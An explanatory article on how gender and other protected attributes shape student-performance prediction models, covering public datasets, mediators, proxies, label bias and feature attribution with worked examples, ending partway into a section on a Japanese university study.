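# Gender and other protected attributes in models that predict student performance

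## What do student-performance models predict, and what do they know about a student?

A student-performance model (a student model, for short) is a statistical or machine-learning model that predicts a student's grade, whether the student will pass or fail, or whether the student will drop out. Many published models come from educational data mining, a research field that applies such methods to school and university records. Gender has long been among the inputs. In *Using Data Mining to Predict Secondary School Student Performance*, Cortez and Silva describe a project from 2000 that used sex and region, among other inputs, to select weak students in Singapore for remedial classes.

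An early warning system is a student model that a school uses to decide which students staff should contact. Bowers (2021), in *Early warning systems and indicators of dropping out of upper secondary school*, says the aim is to direct a school's limited resources to the students most likely to leave without graduating. Staff use the predictions in very different ways. In one American trial that Bowers reports, a half-time staff member in each school monitored ninth-graders for warning signs and arranged support, with mixed results. In other schools, staff simply see the risk on a screen among other figures. Vincent-Lancrin (2023), in *Learning management systems and other digital tools for system and institutional management*, reports that school software increasingly includes analytics, which teachers and administrators usually view on a dashboard.

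A college could also use the same prediction to decide whom to admit. A wrong flag does a student much more harm if it denies them a place on a course than if it leads to an unnecessary call from a tutor.

### Early and late predictions

A model can predict a student's performance before the student arrives, a few weeks into a course, or near the end, and the timing determines what data is available. Fernandes, Holanda and colleagues (2019) built two sets of models for public schools in Brazil's Federal District. One used data available before the school year, and the other added academic data available two months into the year.

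Cortez and Silva measured how much accuracy depends on when in the school year the prediction is made. They predicted whether Portuguese secondary-school students would pass mathematics, which is graded in three periods, with the third grade as the final one. The best method was right for 91.9 percent of students when the inputs included the first two period grades, 83.8 percent when they included only the first, and 70.6 percent when they included neither. Guessing that everybody passes would have been right for 67.1 percent. The 91.9 and 83.8 percent figures come from a rule that repeats the student's latest period result, and none of the four machine-learning methods they tried could beat it on this task.

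The late predictions are accurate, but a teacher could make them from a markbook. According to the notes in UCI's *Student Performance* (2014), the public release of the same data, predicting without the earlier grades is harder but much more useful. For these predictions, the school also has to rely most on what it knows about the student's background.

### From past students to a flag

Training uses records of students whose outcomes the school already knows. Each student is a row in a table, with the inputs (also called features) in some columns and the outcome in another. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the known outcomes well, and the researchers then test it on students they held back. For example, in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models in Student Academic Performance Prediction*, Sandeepa and Mohottala (2025) trained on 90 percent of 480 student records,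 tested on the other 10 percent, and repeated this with 100 different random splits. Once the test results are good enough, the school can use the model to predict outcomes for current students.

A classifier is a model that sorts students into classes such as pass and fail. Most classifiers first estimate the risk as a number between 0 and 1. Two kinds of classifier are very common in this field.

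Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ))

The x's are the inputs and the b's are the weights fitted during training. If x₁ is 1 for male students and 0 for female students, a positive b₁ means that the model predicts a higher risk for a male student than for a female student whose other inputs are identical.

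Boosted-tree models combine many small decision trees, each of which sorts students by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a student has more than seven absences or failed a class last year. Boosting builds the trees in sequence, fits each to the errors that the earlier ones left, and adds up their outputs. Gender can then raise the predicted risk for some students and not for others, such as only those with many absences, so no single weight gives its effect.

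Someone has to choose a threshold to turn the estimated risk into a flag. At a threshold of 0.3, the system flags every student with an estimated risk of 30 percent or more. The mathematics doesn't determine the threshold, and a college with two advisers will probably want a higher one than a college with twenty.

Flags go wrong in two ways, and the usual names for them depend on what counts as "positive". Here positive means "flagged as at risk", so a positive result is bad news, as it is in medical testing. Suppose that 20 students in a year group of 100 are going to fail, and that the model flags 25:

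| | Student fails | Student passes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives) | 70 (true negatives) |

The true positive rate is the share of failing students whom the model flagged, 15 out of 20 or 75 percent. The false positive rate is the share of passing students whom it flagged, 10 out of 80 or 12.5 percent. Lowering the threshold flags more of the students who will fail, but also more of those who will pass. Some papers code a pass as the positive class, so their "false positive" is a student whom the model expected to pass but who failed. The table above counts that student as a false negative, so readers have to swap the terms before comparing figures.

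Accuracy, the share of all students the model classified correctly, hides most of this. It is 85 percent in the example, but a model that flagged nobody would reach 80 percent without helping anyone. The gap can be even smaller in real data. For the Portuguese-language course, Cortez and Silva's best model without earlier grades was right for 85.0 percent of students, while guessing that everyone passes was right for 84.6 percent.

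A warning sign can also raise very few false alarms and still be nearly useless. Bowers points out that every student with a rare combination of problems may drop out, but most dropouts won't have that combination. Bowers and two colleagues compared 110 published predictors of dropout on both their false-alarm rate and the share of dropouts they identified, and found that the vast majority did no better than a random guess.

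### What goes in

Much of the input comes from the records schools keep. Vincent-Lancrin writes that the minimum a school's system typically holds includes each student's address, age, classes, absences and grades, and whether the student qualifies for social benefits, which indicates something about the parents' income.

Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues sort the inputs to these models into types in *Investigating Demographic Features and their Connection to Performance, Predictions, and Fairness*. Demographic features describe a student's background, including gender, age, ethnicity, nationality and the parents' jobs. Performance features record how well the student has done so far, in grades, failed classes or assignment scores. Activity features record what the student does, such as attending, posting in a forum or clicking through course pages. Performance and activity features are together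 called study-related features. A few inputs, like the semester or the subject, don't fit any of these types.

Researchers differ on which features count as demographic. In data from the Open University, Cohausz and colleagues count a student's highest earlier qualification as demographic, although it is also a record of past results. They count earlier attempts at the same course as performance, but a previous team had counted them as demographic. Two papers that report on a model "without demographic features" may therefore have removed different features.

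Alturki and colleagues surveyed 22 studies that predicted student success in higher education, published between 2007 and 2018, and ranked the inputs by how many studies used them. Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues report in *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions* that six of the top ten inputs were demographic: gender, age, income, nationality, marital status and employment status. Gender was the most common of the six, used in 14 studies. The survey is small and doesn't measure how useful the inputs were, and few of the studies reported what any single input contributed.

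Researchers use students' personal details partly because they are convenient. Cohausz and colleagues note that most institutions require students to provide these details, and that researchers can usually get them more easily than activity logs. According to Bowers, early warning systems in actual use often focus instead on things a school can change, such as attendance and failed courses, and leave out family background. The dropout system that the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh deployed is a large exception, since it includes gender among its inputs.

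Gender and ethnicity are also protected attributes, meaning that discrimination law or policy restricts treating people differently because of them. "Demographic feature" is a broader term that includes background details such as a rural address or a mother's job, whether or not any rule protects them.

Most datasets record gender as one of two values. The Portuguese data have a "sex" column with the values F and M, and *Students-Academic-Performance-Dataset* (Abu Amrieh, Hamtini and Aljarah, 2016) has a "gender" column with the values Male and Female. Studies tend to treat the two columns as equivalent. Both datasets lack a value for students who are neither male nor female, so no analysis of this data can show how a model treats such students.

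### The public datasets

Most research on predicting student performance uses data that outsiders cannot get. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (Švábenský, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 74 papers on predicting student outcomes. Only three of those papers used public data, and all three used the same dataset, from the Open University. Public data let researchers check one another's work, and a few public datasets recur in studies of gender and prediction.

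Two other sources are much larger than the Portuguese data and xAPI-Edu, the file that Abu Amrieh and colleagues released. One is OULAD, which covers distance-learning courses in Britain (Kuzilek, Hlosta and Zdrahal, 2017, *Open University Learning Analytics dataset*). The other is PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's secretary-general presented the newest round, PISA 2025, in September 2026 (Cormann, 2026, *International launch of PISA 2025*).

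| Dataset | Size | Place and time | Outcome | Earlier results included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese secondary-school data | 395 mathematics and 649 Portuguese-language records | Two public schools in Alentejo, Portugal, 2005–06 | Final grade from 0 to 20, pass mark 10 | Yes: two period grades and past class failures |
| xAPI-Edu | 480 student records | Students mostly from Kuwait and Jordan, released 2016 | Total mark in three bands (0–69, 70–89, 90–100) | No |
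| OULAD | 32,593 registrations in 22 course runs | Open University, UK, 2013–14 | Final result on the course, including withdrawal | Partly: prior qualification, earlier attempts, assignment scores during the course |
| PISA 2025 | More than 760,000 students | 91 countries and economies | Test scores, mainly science, reading and mathematics | No earlier PISA score, since each student sits the test once |

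Each dataset has quirks that matter for questions about gender. For the Portuguese data, Cortez and Silva collected 788 questionnaires and discarded 111, which leaves 677 students for 1,044 records, so at least 367 students appear in both subjects. Researchers who pool the two files, as Cohausz and colleagues do, count those students twice. If a random split then puts one of a student's records in the training data and the other in the test data, the test is easier than it looks.

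Before publishing OULAD, Kuzilek and colleagues ran software to protect students' identities. It removed or blurred records with unusual combinations of gender, age, region, disability, education and neighbourhood deprivation. This step reduced the number of students in the selected courses from 38,239 to 32,593, or by about 15 percent. The loss will have fallen most heavily on students with rare combinations of characteristics, whom researchers studying unequal treatment would especially want to find.

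PISA has data on many students, but it surveys only a sample, and students answer the background questions in the same round as the test. A model that "predicts" PISA scores therefore shows which characteristics go together with high and low scores, but does not forecast anything a school could act on early.

Results from small datasets are unstable. When Sandeepa and Mohottala trained a neural network on the xAPI-Edu records, its accuracy averaged 61.0 percent when they divided the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, and 79.6 percent when they used ten. Results for one gender are even less stable because they come from fewer students. The dataset has 175 girls, so a test set of one tenth of the records would include about 17. Roughly 26 percent of all the students are in the lowest band, and at that rate four or five of those girls would be in it. If the model misses one more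 of them, the true positive rate for girls drops by 20 points or more. Datasets of this size are common. Švábenský and colleagues found that 172 open education datasets typically cover hundreds of students.

OULAD's age is the other problem. Kuzilek and colleagues found no significant difference between the dataset and the university's later students, but they compared only one course with its 2015 intake. Average reading scores across OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, which the OECD (2026) equates to about a year and a half of learning. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46 percent of students in those countries now use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Asking a chatbot a question leaves no click on the course website, so click counts may no longer mean what they did in 2013.

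A newly published dataset can contain old student records. *A Multi-Source Integrated Benchmark for Student Academic Risk Prediction (Education)* (Elzeki, 2026) provides 11,523 records for training and comparing models. It merges six sources, including xAPI-Edu and secondary-school records from UCI, the archive that hosts the Portuguese data.

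## How does gender get into a prediction?

A learning algorithm fits the patterns in past records, whatever caused them. If boys in those records failed more often than girls, the model will usually predict a higher average risk of failure for boys. The cause still matters to a school because it determines whether the prediction is fair and what happens if the school removes gender from the inputs.

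Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2024), in *What fairness metrics can really tell you*, set out the possible causes as causal diagrams, in which an arrow means "influences". For example, gender → homework → grade means that gender influences how much homework a pupil does, which in turn influences the grade. The influence of gender includes how teachers, parents and classmates treat boys and girls.

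### A year group of 100 pupils

A hypothetical school has 50 girls and 50 boys in one year group. It knows which of them failed a course in an earlier year and wants to predict who will fail this year.

| | Pupils | Failure rate | Pupils who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls without an earlier failure | 40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Girls with an earlier failure | 10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Boys without an earlier failure | 30 | 0.20 | 6 |
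| Boys with an earlier failure | 20 | 0.70 | 14 |

A model that uses both gender and earlier failure can reproduce these rates exactly. Its mean predicted risk is 0.18 for girls (9 out of 50) and 0.40 for boys (20 out of 50), a gap of 0.22.

Suppose the school leaves gender out and trains the model again. The model can only separate pupils with an earlier failure from pupils without one. Of the 70 pupils without an earlier failure, 10 fail, so all 70 get a risk of 0.143. Of the 30 pupils with an earlier failure, 19 fail, so all 30 get a risk of 0.633. The mean risk is now 0.241 for girls and 0.339 for boys, and the gap has fallen from 0.22 to about 0.10.

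Part of the gap remains because twice as many boys as girls have an earlier failure. On average, the new model also overestimates the risk for girls and underestimates it for boys. Its predicted risks add up to about 12 failures among the girls, when 9 will fail, and about 17 among the boys, when 20 will fail.

### Direct and mediated influence

Gender influences the result in two ways in this example. One is direct:

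gender → final result

Boys fail more often than girls with the same record, by 10 percentage points if they have no earlier failure and by 20 if they have one. The other influence runs through the earlier failure:

gender → earlier failure → final result

An input in this middle position is a mediator. One way to calculate how much of the gap it explains is to suppose that the boys had as few earlier failures as the girls. Their mean risk would then be 0.30 instead of 0.40, so the mediator accounts for 0.10 of the gap and the direct influence for the other 0.12. Another way is to suppose that the girls had as many earlier failures as the boys. Their mean risk would then rise from 0.18 to 0.26, which leaves 0.08 for the mediator and 0.14 for the direct influence. Both calculations are legitimate, and their results differ because an earlier failure raises the risk more for boys than for girls.

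"Direct" only means that the influence of gender isn't explained by any of the other inputs. If the school began to record homework, and girls did more of it, homework would explain part of the influence that had been called direct.

Discrimination can also make gender influence the outcome directly. Cohausz and colleagues give the example of a graduate school whose selectors judge women to be less able than men with equally good grades. If this is the only way gender matters, a model without gender will give men and women the same predictions on average. It will be less accurate than a model that includes gender, but only because it doesn't reproduce the selectors' prejudice.

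Mediators are easy to find in school data. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that girls scored 30 points higher than boys in reading on average across OECD countries, so a model that uses reading scores to predict history results will tend to favour girls. Earlier failure can also be a mediator. The OECD's *Gender differences in education, skills and STEM careers* reports that in Latin America boys repeat a school year more often than girls, and that repeating a year raises the risk of dropping out.

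Lehti and Laaninen (2024), in *The gender achievement gap in grades and standardised tests*, measured several mediators at once in Finland. In the PISA 2000 sample, girls' grades in reading and literature were 0.78 standard deviations higher than boys' (a standard deviation measures how widely pupils' results spread around the average). Girls were also more interested in reading, put more effort into schoolwork and handed in homework on time more often. Together, these three differences accounted for 0.27 of the 0.78, including 0.16 from interest in reading alone. This is a statistical breakdown of survey answers, so it doesn't prove that boys who did more homework would have got better grades.

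If the inputs include a mediator that carries all of gender's influence on performance, adding gender doesn't make the prediction more accurate. Removing gender then makes little difference to the average gap between predictions for girls and boys, because they still differ on the mediator.

A mediator can also be unfair. Cohausz and colleagues cite research on letters of recommendation, in which referees praised men more for ability and women more for compassion. A model trained on such letters can put women at a disadvantage even if the data has no gender column.

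### Proxies

Some inputs predict the outcome mainly because they reveal a pupil's gender. Suppose a school records which sport each pupil plays, and that most boys play football and most girls play netball. The sport has no effect on anyone's mathematics. But if boys fail mathematics more often for some other reason, football players will also fail more often:

sport ← gender → mathematics result

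Sport is a proxy for gender here. If the school removes gender but keeps sport, the model can use sport instead and will make nearly the same predictions.

Proxies are hard to avoid when the inputs include text. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They used a language model to convert the essays, CVs, transcripts and reference letters into lists of numbers, then trained a second model to guess each applicant's gender from these numbers. Given one random man and one random woman, the second model correctly identified which was which 99.6 percent of the time. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender from the documents, the model was still right 81.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

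Cohausz and colleagues say that schools should treat a known proxy like the demographic feature it stands for, which usually means removing it, while a mediator may be worth keeping. But it is often unclear whether an input is a proxy or a mediator, since both correlate with gender and with the outcome.

Comparing failure rates can test whether a variable is only a proxy for gender or a mediator that carries all of gender's influence. If sport is only a proxy, boys who play football will fail mathematics as often as boys who don't. If earlier failure is a mediator that carries all of gender's influence, boys and girls with the same record of earlier failure will fail equally often.

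Among the 100 pupils, girls with an earlier failure are 40 percentage points more likely to fail than girls without one, so earlier failure is not just a proxy for gender. Boys also do worse than girls with the same record, so earlier failure doesn't carry all of gender's influence either.

When gender is removed from the model, earlier failure becomes a partial proxy for it. Boys make up 67 percent of the pupils with an earlier failure and 43 percent of the others. If both groups were half boys and half girls, their risks would be 0.60 and 0.15, a difference of 0.45. In the model without gender, the difference is 0.49, and the extra 0.04 comes from the association between earlier failure and gender.

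These tests can't detect causes that nobody recorded. Pupils who failed before may fail again because they missed the foundations of the subject, or because the illness that kept them at home last year is keeping them at home now, and the data would look the same in both cases.

It isn't always clear whether an input is demographic. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, discuss a pupil's age compared with classmates. This looks like a demographic feature, but pupils are often older than their classmates because the school made them repeat a year.

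Software can try to work out the arrows in a causal diagram from data. In *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt tested three such methods with added common-sense rules, such as that grades cannot influence a student's ethnicity and that the final result cannot influence anything before it. The rules improved the diagrams, at least on artificial data where the researchers knew the correct diagram. Without such help, these methods are unreliable in realistic settings.

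### When the outcome itself is biased

A model learns to predict the outcome that the school recorded, which may differ from what the pupil achieved. If a teacher gives boys lower marks than girls for the same work, the diagram is:

knowledge → recorded grade ← gender

*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) calls this label bias, because "label" is the technical name for the recorded outcome.

Researchers look for label bias by comparing teachers' grades with scores on tests whose markers don't know the pupils. *Gender Differences in Teacher Grading Across School Subjects* (Otten, 2026) makes this comparison for German ninth-graders in six subjects, with at least 31,590 pupils in each. Compared with the test scores, the grades favoured girls in every subject, most in German (0.27 standard deviations) and mathematics (0.24), and least in biology (0.07).

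In mathematics, boys scored 0.16 standard deviations higher than girls on the test, but girls' grades were about 0.08 higher than boys'. For the same pupils, a model trained to predict low test scores would therefore give girls the higher average risk, while a model trained to predict low grades would give boys the higher average risk.

Teachers favour girls in some places but not in others. Nennstiel and Gilgen (2024), in *Does chubby Can get lower grades than skinny Sophie?*, list studies from a dozen countries in which girls got better grades than boys with the same test results, but also studies from Sweden and India that found no difference. In one experiment in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, less experienced teachers marked girls down in science and technology subjects, but experienced teachers did not. *Understanding gender bias in teachers' grading* (2022) found no bias on average,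 but teachers differed in line with their gender stereotypes. A school that suspects label bias has to measure it in its own grades, because it can't assume which gender the bias favours.

It is also debatable whether the German gap is bias. Otten points out that teachers may be rewarding effort or good behaviour, which the tests don't measure, and that the data can't separate this from prejudice. The Finnish study gives some support to the effort explanation. Girls' lead was 0.25 standard deviations larger in teachers' grades than in PISA reading scores, and differences in interest, effort and homework were big enough to account for the larger lead. Before a school can say whether its model is biased, it has to decide whether grades should reward homework or measure only what a pupil knows. Homework is a legitimate mediator in the first case, and the same gap is label bias in the second.

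Biased grades can also cause real differences later. *Boys Lag Behind* (Terrier, 2016) compared blind and non-blind marks in French middle schools and found that teachers favoured girls. This favouritism accounted for 21 percent of the ground that boys lost to girls in mathematics over the next three years. The unfair first-year marks were therefore a mediator between gender and later performance, because they influenced what pupils went on to learn.

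Removing gender from the inputs doesn't remove label bias if other inputs reveal gender. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. Reviewers consider degrees in mathematics and statistics equally good and give both 5 points, but they unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men hold 80 percent of the mathematics degrees and women 80 percent of the statistics degrees. A model given only the degree will learn to score mathematics at 5.6 points and statistics at 4.4. It reproduces part of the reviewers' prejudice through the degree, which had seemed a fair basis for judging applicants. The model scores men 0.72 points higher than women on average, compared with 2 points in the reviewers' own scores.

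Isley and colleagues worked out how much of the bias a model inherits. They took the real admission scores, which run from 4 to 20, added points for men and subtracted points for women, and trained models on the altered scores. Gender was not an input. When the bias depends only on gender, the result is:

bias in the predictions = bias without the alteration + (men's average bonus − women's average bonus) × how strongly the inputs reveal gender

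To measure the last factor, the researchers rewrote each application to look male or female and recorded how much the estimated probability that the applicant was male changed. It changed by 0.91, where 1 would mean that the inputs reveal gender perfectly. So if men gain one point and women lose one, the model's predictions include about 1.8 points of that 2-point difference. When the change was largest, at 2.5 points each way, almost no women remained among the top fifth of applicants.

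Experiments outside education support this. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset that records whether people earn more than $50,000, in which the other inputs revealed gender very well. A model trained on the original data recognised high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 8 percentage points. Falsely marking a fifth of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners increased the difference to 21 points. In an employment dataset whose inputs revealed ethnicity only weakly, even falsifying all the favourable labels of the disadvantaged group increased the difference only from 5 to 9 points. In a student model, the equivalent of missing a high earner is a false positive, which flags a student who is going to pass.

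Ceccon and colleagues could detect the damage because they left the labels in their test data unchanged. A school usually has only one set of grades, so if those grades are biased, a model that learned the bias will look accurate when tested on them.

### When gender distorts an input

Predictions can be biased even when the recorded outcomes are fair. Isley and colleagues found signs of this before they altered any scores. Their model rated an application about 0.6 points lower when they rewrote it to look male, although the estimate was imprecise. They found no significant difference between the scores of men and women with similar qualifications, so the admissions staff were probably not the cause. More likely, converting the text into numbers lost information about some qualification that was more common among women, and the model used gender as a proxy for it.

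They suggest that something similar may have happened at Amazon, where an experimental hiring model marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Most people blamed prejudice in past hiring decisions, but missing information could have had the same effect.

Ashurst and colleagues analyse a clearer case with a music course. Students take a first test and later a final test, and musical aptitude affects both results. The first test is biased against women, while the final test is fair:

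gender → first test ← aptitude → final test

Half the women and half the men have high aptitude. In the final test, 95 percent of high-aptitude students pass and 5 percent of the others do. Men and women therefore do equally well in that test, and a fair model would give both groups an average failure risk of 0.50. In the first test, all high-aptitude men pass, but only 90 percent of high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude students of either gender, 5 percent pass. The table shows the risk of failing the final test that the best possible model predicts with and without gender as an input.

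| | First test only | First test and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Women who passed the first test | 0.095 | 0.097 |
| Men who passed the first test | 0.095 | 0.093 |
| Women who failed the first test | 0.905 | 0.864 |
| Men who failed the first test | 0.905 | 0.950 |
| All women | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| All men | 0.480 | 0.500 |

A model that doesn't use gender has to treat every failure in the first test alike. More women than men failed the test, so the model predicts a higher average risk for women, although they do just as well in the end. Adding gender lets the model correct for this bias. Every man who failed the test has low aptitude, but about one in ten of the women who failed has high aptitude, so the predicted risk should be lower for women who failed than for men who failed.

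Removing gender therefore creates a gap of 0.04 in the music course, whereas it more than halved the gap in the year group of 100 pupils. The two cases have different diagrams because gender influenced the outcome among the 100 pupils but influences only the first test in the music course. There, the model needs a student's gender to use that test score correctly.

The correction slightly raises the predicted risk for women who passed the first test, because that test is a less accurate guide to women's aptitude. Ashurst and colleagues note that these women may find this unfair.

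Ashurst and colleagues proved that if gender is an input, the average gender gap in the best possible model's predictions will be no larger than the gap in the recorded outcomes. This holds for the usual ways of training a model to estimate a risk, but not for a yes-or-no flag. Suppose mathematics graduates have a 49 percent risk of failing a hiring test, and statistics graduates 51 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the model flags every statistics graduate and no mathematics graduates. If 80 percent of the women studied statistics and 80 percent of the men studied mathematics, a gap of 1.2 percentage points in failure rates becomes a gap of 60 points in the flags. The proof also doesn't protect against label bias, since a model that reproduces the gap in unfair grades is still unfair.

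Schools could easily have the same problem as the music course. If teachers' grades favour girls and a model uses them to predict the result of an anonymously marked exam, the grades are a distorted input. Boys will know more than girls with the same grades, so a model that doesn't use gender will overestimate boys' risk of failing. If the model predicts next year's teacher grades instead, the outcome will be biased as well.

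This would be hard to spot in practice, because nobody records aptitude or motivation. In *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs*, Cohausz and colleagues describe two courses that students are more likely to pass if they are motivated. The professor of one course discriminates against one gender. Without data on motivation, software that draws causal diagrams will probably show gender directly affecting the results of both courses. One clue is that gender appears to have opposite effects on the two results. In the music course, women do worse than men in the first test, but among the students who failed it, women do better than men in the final test. When this happens, the researchers advise a school to keep both gender and the distorted input, or to remove both. Removing both can make the model much less accurate.

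Nobody knows how often removing gender widens the gap in real schools. Researchers disagree about whether to remove it. Cohausz and colleagues have tested removing it on four education datasets.

### Too few students in a group

A model can also learn a gender difference that exists only by chance. Suppose an engineering course has four women each year, and women on such courses pass 70 percent of the time. All four will pass in about one year out of four. A model trained on data from one of those years may learn that women never fail, and would then miss a woman who needs help the next year. Cohausz and colleagues describe this as overfitting to a rare characteristic, when other inputs could have explained the results.

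A shortage of women in the training data could also do harm, even in a model without a gender input. If nearly everyone in the data is male, the model will learn which warning signs matter for men, and these may differ for women. Ceccon and colleagues tested this and found less harm than they expected. When they removed 80 percent of the women from training data on income, the gap between how often the model recognised high-earning men and high-earning women rose only from 8 to 9 percentage points. It reached 21 points only when they removed all the women. In most of their other datasets, even removing the whole disadvantaged group made no significant difference.

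The experiment's models did not have the protected attribute as an input, so the experiment cannot show how often a model learns a false pattern from data on only a few women. It does suggest that collecting more data on women is not always the best remedy. When a fifth of the favourable labels for the disadvantaged group were false, leaving that group out of the training data often gave a slightly smaller difference than including it.

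## When does gender become one of the strongest predictors?

Gender tends to rank high when a model has few earlier results for each student, for example when a college makes predictions before or at entry. It also ranks high when girls and boys differ a lot in the outcome, or when another input makes gender more informative. In a small dataset, it can rank first by chance.

Researchers usually rank inputs by feature attribution, which measures how much each input contributed to the predictions. The most common kind is the SHAP value, an input's share of the difference between one student's prediction and the average prediction. The ranking uses the average size of each input's SHAP values across all students, regardless of whether they raise or lower the prediction.

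### What "dominates" can mean

A researcher who writes that gender dominates a model may mean that it has the highest average attribution, that removing it reduces accuracy the most, or that removing it changes the most flags. These three measures can give very different impressions of the same model. In the hypothetical year group of 100 pupils, the model used gender and earlier failure to predict who would fail. Under one common way of computing SHAP values, gender accounts for about a quarter of the total attribution and earlier failure for the rest. The table shows what happens to the flags if the school retrains the model without gender.

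| Threshold | Flagged with gender | Flagged without gender | Flags that change | Accuracy with and without gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 60 | 30 | 30 boys lose theirs | 61% and 79% |
| 0.30 | 30 | 30 | None | 79% and 79% |
| 0.60 | 20 | 30 | 10 girls gain one | 79% and 79% |

At a threshold of 0.30, both models flag exactly the pupils with an earlier failure, so gender doesn't affect who is flagged. At 0.60, ten girls gain a flag, but accuracy stays the same because five of them fail and five pass. At 0.15, removing gender raises accuracy, but the model then finds 19 of the 29 pupils who fail instead of 25, a worse result for a school that chose a low threshold to miss few of them.

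AUC measures a model's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random pupil who fails than to a random pupil who passes, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Here the AUC is 0.79 with both inputs, 0.75 without gender and 0.63 without earlier failure. Earlier failure is the stronger predictor, but at the lowest threshold gender still determines whether 30 of the 100 pupils are flagged.

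### How reading scores can make gender matter more

Suppose a school wants to predict maths scores. Girls average 72 in reading and 63 in maths, while boys average 65 in reading and 68 in maths. Within each gender, each extra point in reading goes with 0.8 more points in maths.

If gender is the only input, the model adds 5 points for a boy, which is the raw gap. If reading is an input too, the best-fitting formula is:

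predicted maths score = 5.4 + 0.8 × reading score + 10.6 if the student is a boy

The model still predicts the correct averages, 5.4 + 57.6 = 63 for girls and 5.4 + 52 + 10.6 = 68 for boys, but the gender coefficient has more than doubled. Boys score 7 points lower in reading, which on its own would lower their predicted maths score by 5.6 points. The coefficient of 10.6 offsets those 5.6 points and adds the 5 points by which boys are actually ahead in maths.

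For a formula of this kind, with the same slope for both genders:

gender coefficient = raw gap − slope × boys' lead in the other input

With reading as the earlier result, the gender coefficient is 5 − 0.8 × (−7) = 10.6. If reading is replaced with an earlier maths test in which boys were 5 points ahead, and the slope stays at 0.8, the coefficient falls to 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 1. Gender ranks lower as a predictor when the earlier results contain the same gender gap as the outcome, and higher when their gap is in the opposite direction.

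The 10.6 points are the difference in math scores between boys and girls with the same reading score, not the effect of being a boy on mathematical ability. A reading score of 72 is average for girls but higher than most boys get, so a boy with that score is probably a strong student in other respects too.

The same data can also produce a large bonus for girls. Suppose that within each gender the standard deviation is 14 points for reading and 15 for maths. Each extra point in maths then goes with about 0.7 more points in reading, so a model that predicts reading from maths adds 7 + 0.7 × 5 = 10.5 points for a girl. Anyone who interpreted both gender coefficients as differences in ability would conclude that each gender leads by more than 10 points in its better subject, but the actual gaps are 5 points in maths and 7 in reading.

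The coefficient is still useful for prediction. With these standard deviations, adding gender reduces a model's typical error from 11.2 to 10.0 points if the model already uses reading scores, but only from 15.2 to 15.0 if it has no other inputs.

Gender can matter even more for the flags. Suppose the school flags everyone with a predicted maths score below 55, and that scores follow a bell curve within each gender:

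| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Actually score below 55 | 30% | 19% |
| Flagged by a model with reading and gender | 24% | 12% |
| Flagged by a model with reading only | 10% | 21% |

Without gender as an input, the model flags twice as many boys as girls, although more girls need help. The first test in the music course caused the same problem.

Even so, gender doesn't have the highest attribution in this example. If half the students are boys, its average attribution is half the coefficient, or 5.3 points, compared with about 9 for reading. In a selective school where everyone reads about equally well, reading would have a smaller attribution, so gender could rank first even with the same coefficient.

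### Spain: gender came first for one student

*Understanding the Disparities in Mathematics Performance* (Gomez-Talal, Bote-Curiel and Rojo-Alvarez, 2025) named gender among the critical factors in mathematics results in Spain. The study used the PISA 2018 records of 26,657 students, after removing about a quarter of the original sample because of missing answers. The inputs included gender, region, the number of books at home, household possessions, the parents' countries of birth, and how the student would react to a suspicious email offering a free phone. They did not include school grades or scores in other PISA subjects.

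The researchers sorted students into low, medium and high scorers and trained separate models to tell each pair of levels apart. The table compares their chosen models with guessing the more common level for every student.

| Levels compared | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of guessing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 73% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Medium and high | 71% | 88% | 0.71 |
| Low and high | 86% | 84% | 0.93 |

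Accuracy understates how well the models perform, because the researchers trained them on equal numbers of students from each level, so they label too many students as high scorers. AUC is a fairer measure, but the model for medium and high scorers is the weakest by both measures. Only 22 percent of the students it labelled high were high scorers.

The evidence about gender comes from this weakest model, the one for medium and high levels. Gomez-Talal and colleagues explained the predictions for six students, the two most extreme cases in each comparison, but didn't rank the inputs over all students. In this model, gender came first for the high scorer and third for the medium scorer. It wasn't among the top three inputs for the other four students. The number of books at home came first for five of the six.

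It is also unclear whether being female predicted a higher or a lower score. The paper treats being female as a sign of a high score, but it also reports that 8 percent of Spanish boys and 5.5 percent of girls reached the top two PISA levels in mathematics, and it doesn't explain the mismatch. Six extreme cases are too few to show that gender is a main factor in Spanish students' results, and the researchers recommend a ranking over all students as the next step.

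Girls usually read better than boys, so adding PISA reading scores to the inputs would probably have made gender a stronger predictor, as in the example with reading and maths.

### Japan: gender ranked just behind grades and English

*Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, by Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues, gives much firmer evidence that gender can rank high among predictors. They studied 2,457 students who entered a private university in Japan in 2016 or 2017, and predicted whose first-term grade average would fall below 2.0 out of 4. About a fifth of the students' averages did. The inputs were information a college has at the start: gender, age, department, type of admission, home region, high-school grades, the high school's rank, and scores on English, Japanese and maths tests that every student took in the first few weeks.

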